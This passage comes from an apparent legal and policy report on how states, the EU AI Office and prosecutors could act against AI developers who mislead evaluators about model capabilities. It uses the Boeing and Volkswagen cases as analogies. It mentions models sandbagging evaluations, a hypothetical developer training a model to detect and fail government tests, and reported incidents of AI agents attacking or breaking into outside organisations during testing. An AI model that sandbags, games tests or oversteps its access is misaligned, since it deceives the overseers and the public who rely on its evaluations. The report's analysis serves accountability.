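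The point about other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, which bears on the nuisance claim and the unfair prong. It is a weak answer to the deception charge, because if OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, its competitors' difficulties do not make the promise true. The later improvements could persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary or that the penalty should be lower, but they do not change what customers read before July.

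As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on the accusations, and the filing was the latest reported step in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What would carry over to understated capabilities

The comparison between public assurances and internal practice would apply almost unchanged to AI developers. If a developer announces that it tested a model without safety filters, and the logs show that the filters were on, the state can prove the statement misleading without asking a court to decide how dangerous the model is. The same is true if a developer promises a particular test in its safety framework and never runs it.

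A bare claim that a model lacks some ability is harder to challenge. In the OpenAI case, nobody disputes that the models can hack, because they did it. A state that accused a developer of hiding its model's skill with pathogens might have no incident to point to, and would have to rely on an unpublished test result from the developer's files that showed more skill than the published one. The developer could raise the unsettled-science defence, but it would have to explain why it published one result and left out the other.

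It also matters who was misled. California alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. If a developer gave a false answer only to METR, the state would have to argue that the falsehood reached the public through METR's published findings. SB 53 also covers private statements about catastrophic risk, so it could be the safer choice in that case.

The nuisance claim would be the hardest to apply here. A misleading test score does not interfere with anyone's rights until somebody acts on it, so the state would have to show that the developer released a model that endangered the public. If courts followed the lead-paint case, the state would probably also have to prove that the developer knew of the danger, which would restore much of the burden that consumer-protection law otherwise removes.

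### Florida and the eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they falsely assured users that the product was safe while disregarding warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). To collect that penalty, Florida must show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair, and it must prove more than that to win on the fraud count.

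Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Materiality should be easier to prove in all nine suits than in the pathogen example, because a parent choosing a chatbot cares whether it is safe for a child.

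## Investigations and fines by the European Commission

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission question companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, and fine them for wrong answers, even if the mistake was careless and harmed nobody. An attorney general who suspects a misleading safety report, by contrast, has to start from something the developer has already said. The Commission can also demand access to a model, test it and require its withdrawal from the European market. By early December 2026, it had sent many questions to developers but had not announced a fine.

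### What developers owe the AI Office

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

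The code of practice turns these general duties into specific promises. Signatories' efforts to elicit a model's capabilities must match those of likely misusers and reflect the tools the model will have in real use. Signatories must also give their testers adequate time, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks. The Model Report they send to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more, which makes it harder for a developer to show only the model's most harmless answers.

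The report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why no outsider tested the model. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access for further research. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish their findings.

The code is voluntary, so breaking it does not automatically breach the Act. A developer can show that it met its legal duties in another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send other developers more requests for information. This gives developers a reason to sign, but it could also mean that the Commission takes longer to discover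 when a signatory has been deceptive.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* instead gives 2 August 2025 for the power to impose fines, which is the date developers' duties began. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

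### Why a wrong answer is a breach in itself

The Commission normally starts an investigation by using Article 91 of the AI Act to request the developer's compliance documents and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for their answers.

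Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows a fine if the developer supplied a misleading answer "intentionally or negligently". The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the answer changed its decision.

Suppose the Commission asks the developer in the pathogen example for the results of every uplift trial, and the developer sends only the result of the standard trial. The answer is incomplete because it leaves out the 45% result. As under SB 53, the developer could be liable even if the lawyer who wrote the answer had never heard of the omitted trial, because the company may have been negligent in not asking its testers. A complete and accurate list of scores should not lead to a fine, even if undetected sandbagging by the model had lowered them.

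It is less clear whether the same fine covers statements that a developer volunteers, such as a sentence in its Model Report. Article 101 mentions misleading information immediately after requests under Article 91, and Article 91 mentions the fine only in connection with a request. A developer could therefore argue that the fine covers only answers to formal requests. The Commission can avoid this dispute by formally asking the developer to confirm what it wrote. It could also argue that a report based on inadequate tests breaches the Act's separate duty to evaluate the model.

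### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Some coverage came later, such as the AFP story *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, which Boursorama published on 1 September 2026.

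Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright but only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them. She said the requests left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

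The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The question about evaluators' access is useful because the Commission can check the answer against what evaluators publish. For example, if a developer claimed to have given Transluce everything Transluce asked for, Transluce's list of refused requests could contradict that claim.

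Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". EU merger control uses the same term for a request that a company can ignore without a fine, although it can be fined for answering falsely. The AI Act does not make this distinction, but the Commission seems to follow a similar practice. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a developer does not answer the first, and that the developer risks a fine if it ignores both. A developer that is unsure of the facts would therefore be safer asking for more time than guessing.

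### Access to the model

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and for permission to inspect and change the system while it is running. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum connection speed.

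The Commission's terms of access are much stronger than those that Apollo and Transluce accepted at OpenAI. Access to the weights would let the Commission compare the model it is testing with the released version. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see the testers' questions and prepare the model for them. A developer that supplied a weaker model would risk a fine for failing to give access to the right one.

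The Commission may struggle to find suitable experts. Before appointing one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other model provider, during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models usually gained it by working with developers. A developer can also object that an expert is not independent.

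### Restricting or recalling a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to meet its documentation and other basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

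A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them legally binding and close the case, as it often does in competition cases. Commitments useful to a misled evaluator would include rerunning the tests under an outsider's control and publishing every result. If the developer later broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen the case.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A false answer about a harmless model could lead to a fine but would be a weak reason for a recall. If the false answer hid the 45% result, the model's danger could justify stronger measures.

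The Commission has started to mention these powers in public. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) reported his statement in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

### How the Commission imposes a fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

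Under Article 101 of the Act, a model developer that misleads the Commission or fails to provide information or access can be fined up to 3%. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify certain AI systems.

The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes, and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The developer can see the evidence against it, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted file. When setting the fine, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the developer promised under the code. The Court of Justice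 of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a developer that avoids a fine by deceiving the Commission again could still be fined.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a new request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. If a developer gave a false answer on 1 March 2027 and the Commission took no further step, it would have until 1 March 2032 to impose a fine. A new request in February 2031 would extend the deadline to February 2036, but no later request could extend it beyond 1 March 2037. Only a court challenge could extend it further, by the time the challenge took.

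The Commission adopted these procedural rules on 20 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Reports from October about draft rules concern a separate regulation for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. That draft has a similar five-year period and ten-year limit, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The consultation on that draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

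### What Facebook and General Electric paid

The Commission has not yet fined a developer for misleading it about an AI model, but it has long fined companies for misleading it about mergers. Two of the merger cases involved false statements about what a company's technology could do or what the company was developing.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission in its merger filing, and again in answer to a request, that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that this had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. Facebook said its errors were unintentional, but the Commission concluded that the company had been at least negligent. In May 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million, treating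 the two incorrect statements as separate breaches.

In January 2017, General Electric asked the European Commission for permission to buy LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. It said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. General Electric withdrew its filing and submitted a corrected one. In April 2019, the Commission fined it €52 million.

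The false statements did not change the result of either merger review. The Commission left its approval of the WhatsApp deal in place because the approval had not depended on Facebook's claim, and it approved the LM Wind purchase after receiving the correct information. The Commission could likewise fine a developer for hiding a test even if it would have let the developer keep selling the model. General Electric's answer also affected the review the Commission was then conducting of a competitor's merger. A false test result from one AI developer could also distort an official's view of the risks from similar models.

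The fines were modest compared with the maximum of 1% of turnover for each breach. Facebook's was about 0.4% of its turnover in the previous year, and General Electric's was about 0.05%. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would pay about €88 million at Facebook's rate or €10 million at General Electric's. The Commission could justify more under the AI Act, because the maximum is three times as high and a false answer could conceal a danger to the public. Facebook's fine was also reduced because it cooperated, and a developer that fought the case could not expect the same reduction. Whether such a fine would deter deception also depends on the chance of being caught.

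### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the questions to two incidents that summer: OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

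It is unclear how many of these questions were new. Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models, which the August requests also covered. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October and reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organisations in the EU.

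On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is stronger if the company already sold the model when it ran the tests or began selling it later.

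The same dispute could arise over a misleading capability evaluation if a developer argued that a dangerous result came from a research version outside the Act. The developer could object to the Commission's question on that ground, but this would not justify a false answer, and the Commission could reply that it needed the result to judge the released model. California's accusation that OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents shows how an incomplete answer might become a separate case. If the Commission asked for a full list and the developer negligently supplied only part of it, the Commission could try to fine the developer for the omission without first proving that each incident broke the Act.

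### What outsiders can do

An outside evaluator cannot force the Commission to open a case, but it can give officials a reason to ask the relevant questions. The best way to proceed depends on who has the evidence.

A company that builds its own product on the developer's model (a "downstream provider" under the Act) can file a formal complaint. A software company might do this if it chose a model because of a safety report and then learned about the unrestricted trial. The complaint should identify the model, the facts and the rule the developer broke. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later plans to close them without a fine, it must first hear the company's views.

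An independent evaluator such as METR usually does not qualify, because it tests the model without building a product on it. The AI Office also has a complaint tool that anyone can use, but it covers AI systems the office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot, and not the underlying models. The evaluator can still write to the office informally, and the evaluator's staff may be able to use the EU whistleblower tool.

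An evaluator could also take its evidence to the 60-member scientific panel. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, and the Commission can respond by testing the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. This may be the most useful route for an evaluator that has test records but no access to the developer's files, because the panel's members can judge whether a suspicious difference in scores deserves an investigation.

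None of these routes pays the person who reports the deception. Any fine goes into public funds, so an evaluator that wants to recover its costs still needs a contract or fraud claim.

### Why the Commission still depends on developers

The Commission can require a developer to answer its questions, but it may not know which questions to ask. If only the developer knows about the unrestricted trial, it could decide that the trial was not relevant to a broad request for "relevant evaluations". A request for every trial that measured biological uplift, including abandoned ones, would be harder to evade. In the merger cases, the Commission discovered one false statement through the company's own announcement and the other through a third party.

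Articles 91 to 93 also give the Commission no power to search a model developer's offices. For AI systems, however, Rijo reports that a law adopted in July 2026 lets the Commission inspect companies whose systems the AI Office supervises. If a misleading test concerned both a chatbot and its underlying model, investigators might be able to obtain records through the chatbot inquiry that they could not seize in an inquiry into the model alone.

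The AI Office prefers to start with discussion. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Discussion can correct an honest mistake faster than a formal investigation. It works less well against deliberate deception, because it gives the developer time to learn what the office suspects, and a misleading remark in an informal meeting may not carry the penalty for a false answer.

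Staffing limits how many answers the AI Office can check. The office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Christoph nevertheless considers the office seriously short of resources and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts could help, but few people can evaluate frontier models.

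Even a successful case may take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. A developer can release several new models in that time. Interim measures could protect the public sooner, but the Commission would need early evidence of a breach and an urgent danger. Much of that evidence would probably be in the developer's files.

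## Criminal prosecution

The European Commission can fine a company for a careless answer, but a US federal prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone meant to deceive. Prosecution can be worth the effort because a court can imprison the people responsible and a convicted company can lose its government contracts. An evaluator cannot bring charges itself, but it can take its evidence to the Justice Department or to the inspector general of the agency that the developer misled.

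### Which lies are federal crimes

Whether a lie is a federal crime depends largely on its intended recipient. The federal government tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The most directly applicable offence is making false statements. *18 U.S. Code § 1001* sets a usual maximum of five years in prison for anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. This probably covers false statements to CAISI, although a developer might argue that CAISI's tests are outside that jurisdiction because it cannot license or ban a model. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), which concerned a man who had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, the Supreme Court held that "jurisdiction" covers any matter within an agency's lawful authority, even if the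 agency has no power to make a binding decision about it.

Lying to METR for METR's own report would not normally violate Section 1001, but it could if METR was supplying its findings to CAISI for a federal review. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor lied on a security form, which his employer sent to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he actually knew a federal agency was involved. The connection to a federal matter is much weaker if an official just happens to read what an evaluator has published.

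Conspiracy to defraud the United States, under Section 371, requires at least two people to agree to obstruct a government function dishonestly, and one of them to take a step towards doing so. The government need not lose money. Two employees who agree to deceive CAISI about the unrestricted trial could commit this offence. *Tanner v. United States* (1987) concerned an electricity cooperative with a federally guaranteed loan. The Supreme Court held that defrauding a private body is not defrauding the United States just because the body receives federal support. But people can defraud the government through a private intermediary, for example by giving an evaluator false results so that it will pass them on to CAISI.

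Section 1519 covers anyone who falsifies, destroys or conceals records to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper handling of a federal matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors could charge an employee who edited test logs before sending them to CAISI, even if nobody had opened an investigation. If the employee edited them only to fool a private evaluator, with no federal matter in mind, the section would not apply.

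Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through material deception, using interstate or international communications such as email. The victim can be private. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued video poker licences were not its property, so lying to get one did not defraud the state of property. A developer that lies to get a reassuring finding from CAISI or METR could similarly argue that the finding was not the evaluator's property. If the developer then uses the finding to sell the model to a bank, the bank could be the victim. Prosecutors would not have to show that the developer meant to cause the bank a loss. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), upholding the convictions of a painting contractor and its manager, who had won public contracts by lying about a supplier.

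| Offence | Lie to CAISI | Lie meant only for a private evaluator | Lie to a private evaluator that reports to the government | Usual maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements (Section 1001) | Yes | No | Yes, if the evaluator's work is part of a federal matter | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (Section 371) | Yes, if at least two people agreed to it | No | Yes, if they aimed to deceive the government | 5 years |
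| Falsifying records (Section 1519) | Yes, if someone tampered with records to influence CAISI's work | No | Yes, if the aim was to influence a federal matter | 20 years |
| Wire fraud (Section 1343) | Only as part of a scheme to obtain money or property | Same | Same | 20 years |

US law holds a corporation responsible, along with the employee, for crimes the employee commits within the scope of the job and for the corporation's benefit (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). As in civil fraud, a person must have the guilty mind, so a model's own undetected sandbagging is not a crime.

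### Why a voluntary answer must still be true

CAISI's testing is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to answer its questions, but deliberately lying in an answer is still a crime. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited a union official at home and asked whether he had taken money from a company whose workers the union represented. He could have declined to answer, but he falsely said "no", and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under Section 1001.

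A misleading answer that is literally true is much harder to prosecute. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 in three loans from a bank that later failed. He told representatives of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had taken over collecting the debt, that he had borrowed $110,000. According to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, March 2025)* (2025), that was the amount of only one of the loans, and he did not mention the other two. A jury convicted him under Section 1014, which prohibits false statements made to influence the FDIC.

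In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 1014 does not cover statements that are misleading but true. It returned the case to the lower courts, which could still consider whether Thompson's statement was false. The ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren't illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says* reports that he had already served his four-month sentence.

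Suppose CAISI asks the developer in the pathogen example for the highest score in any of its uplift trials. The answer "It was 22%" is false, and giving it is a crime if the person answering knows about the 45% result and lies wilfully. "Our standard trial produced 22%" is true but avoids the question. Defence lawyers would argue that *Thompson* protects this second answer, because Section 1001 also uses the word "false". Prosecutors could reply that Section 1001 adds the word "fraudulent", and that fraud has long included half-truths. Until a court settles the point, CAISI should keep asking until the answer is plainly true or false.

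Section 1001 has a separate clause for anyone who "falsifies, conceals, or covers up" a material fact by a trick, scheme or device. Concealment does not require a false statement, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the fact, so the clause generally covers the evasive answer only if the developer had such a duty. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal official had asked his agency's ethics staff about a golf trip with a lobbyist and left out the lobbyist's interest in the agency's property. The D.C. Circuit overturned his concealment convictions because speaking to the staff did not create a legal duty to disclose everything.

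A developer that volunteers one trial may therefore have no duty to disclose the other. A regulation or official form that required developers to report every result would create a clearer duty than a general promise to cooperate. CAISI could also ask the developer to sign a statement that it has listed all its uplift trials. Leaving out the unrestricted trial would then make the statement false, and prosecutors would not need to rely on the concealment clause.

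### How Boeing misled the FAA

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up in one extreme manoeuvre. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted training that pilots could complete on a computer or tablet in a few hours. Simulator training could have cost the company up to $1 million per plane, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*.

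According to the facts Boeing admits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), its employees told the training group in June 2015 that MCAS could activate only in that extreme, high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing later extended the software to nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, including speeds used near takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally approved the cheaper training in August 2016.

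In November 2016, one of Boeing's technical pilots noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. Neither corrected the training group's mistake. A week later, the first pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the group's report because it was outside normal flight conditions, and he repeated the request in January. The final report did not mention MCAS, so neither did US airlines' pilot manuals. MCAS activated on the two flights that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

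Boeing's agreement dates the conspiracy from November 2016, when the pilots learned that the group had relied on outdated information, so the 2015 briefing was not part of the crime. A developer that discovered its model had been sandbagging would likewise have to choose between correcting its earlier, honest report and continuing to rely on it. Boeing's case also shows that disclosing information to one group of officials does not excuse deceiving another. If the developer in the pathogen example gave the 45% result to a defence agency, it could still defraud CAISI.

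### The Boeing settlements and the pilot's acquittal

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy under Section 371 and signed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, promising to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Michigan Public (2021) reported that a conviction would have threatened Boeing's future government contracts. The criminal penalty equalled what Boeing admitted saving on simulator training, so by itself it only took back that gain.

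Prosecutors did not require Boeing to have an independent monitor in 2021, because they attributed the deception to specific individuals and did not think misconduct was pervasive at the company (PubKGroup). They charged only one of those individuals, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he deceived the FAA and schemed to obtain tens of millions of dollars for Boeing from its airline customers. The airlines' money mattered because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the FAA's training decision was not property.

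Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software changes and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat (AVweb, *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*). In March 2022, the jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud (Koenig, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). One juror suggested that the problem was more a failure of communication by Boeing and the FAA, according to FLYING. Boeing's admission of guilt did not prove that Forkner was guilty, because the jury had to be sure of what he personally knew and intended, and an ambiguous chat could be read innocently.

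The families objected that prosecutors had negotiated the 2021 deal without consulting them. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that they were legally victims of Boeing's crime and that the Justice Department had violated their right to confer with it. He later ruled that he could not grant them a remedy, and in December 2023 an appeals court called their challenge premature.

In January 2024, a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud programme sufficiently to manufacturing and quality control. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, citing concerns about its terms for an independent monitor.

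Boeing and prosecutors signed the non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay a second $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. The two penalties total $487.2 million, which is twice the gain Boeing admitted and, according to prosecutors, the maximum fine. Boeing must hire a compliance consultant, and its executives must later certify that the company kept its promises. The agreement treats these certificates as statements under Section 1001, so a false one could lead to a new prosecution.

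Fourteen families opposed dropping the charge and more than 60 did not, according to The Texas Lawbook. The Justice Department said that Boeing might escape further punishment if the case went to trial (Michigan Public, 2025). Judge O'Connor doubted this because Boeing had already confessed. He agreed with the objecting families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reported. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he could not refuse merely for disagreeing with the department about the public interest.

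The families appealed and lost. In March, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so any challenge to it was moot. It also found that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 deal by video call, and that victims' rights law did not let the court review the decision to drop the charge. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had first told the families they were too early and then that they were too late. The court denied a rehearing in May and formally closed the appeal in June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

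Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments from the new fund were due to begin in September. Equal shares come to about $1.28 million for each person killed. An evaluator that refers a case to prosecutors would probably have even less influence over the outcome than the victims' families had, because it has no right even to be consulted unless it can show that the crime directly harmed it.

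### Volkswagen's software and its guilty plea

Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that would both sell well and meet US limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they instead wrote the test-detecting software that later led to the FTC's advertising case. The software recognised the official tests by their published driving pattern, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

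Researchers at West Virginia University published results in 2014 showing that Volkswagen cars' emissions on the road differed from those in the laboratory. Regulators then asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions for more than 18 months. Its employees blamed innocent technical problems, and the company later admitted that employees had destroyed documents. The false explanations and missing documents gave prosecutors evidence of guilt that a bad test result alone could not have.

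Volkswagen, unlike Boeing, was criminally convicted, after pleading guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The court accepted a $2.8 billion criminal penalty the following month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The company also received three years' probation and an independent monitor. It agreed to pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, in addition to settlements worth $15.7 billion announced in 2016.

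Two Volkswagen employees pleaded guilty and went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years. Officers had arrested him in Miami on his way home to Germany from a holiday (Digital Trends).

Prosecutors also charged several more senior people, including the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. Most were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison. IAV, an engineering contractor that helped develop the software, agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $35 million.

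The closest AI equivalent to the Volkswagen case would be a developer that trained its model to recognise CAISI's test questions and fail them. The training data and instructions would be strong evidence of a plan, as Volkswagen's code was, and a contractor that knowingly helped could share the blame. A better score after release would be weaker evidence of cheating than a road emissions test, because better elicitation could explain the improvement.

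The two US prison sentences followed guilty pleas, so they do not show whether a jury would have found the evidence easy to follow. Liang pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate four months before prosecutors announced the company's plea, which shows the value of charging engineers early.

### Fraud offences in the United Kingdom

Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers misleading statements more clearly than Section 1001 does. A representation is "false" under the Act if it is untrue or misleading and the speaker knows that it is, or might be. The evasive answer that *Thompson* might protect in the United States could therefore be fraud in Britain. The speaker must also be dishonest and intend to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss, in money or other property. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone believed the statement or lost anything. The maximum sentence is ten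 years.

If a developer lied to the UK AI Security Institute to start selling its model sooner, prosecutors could argue that it intended a financial gain. Failing to disclose information is harder to prosecute, because the Fraud Act 2006 penalises it only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. The institute's non-binding agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic probably do not create that duty.

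Since September 2025, Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has made it an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Prosecutors must prove that an employee or other associated person committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its customers. As Slabe explains, the organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

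Prosecutors do not have to show that any executive knew about the fraud. If a test manager in London sent the institute a false score to speed up a launch, the developer would have to defend its procedures. Its defence would be stronger if someone outside the launch team had checked answers to evaluators against the test logs.

### Proposals for new AI offences

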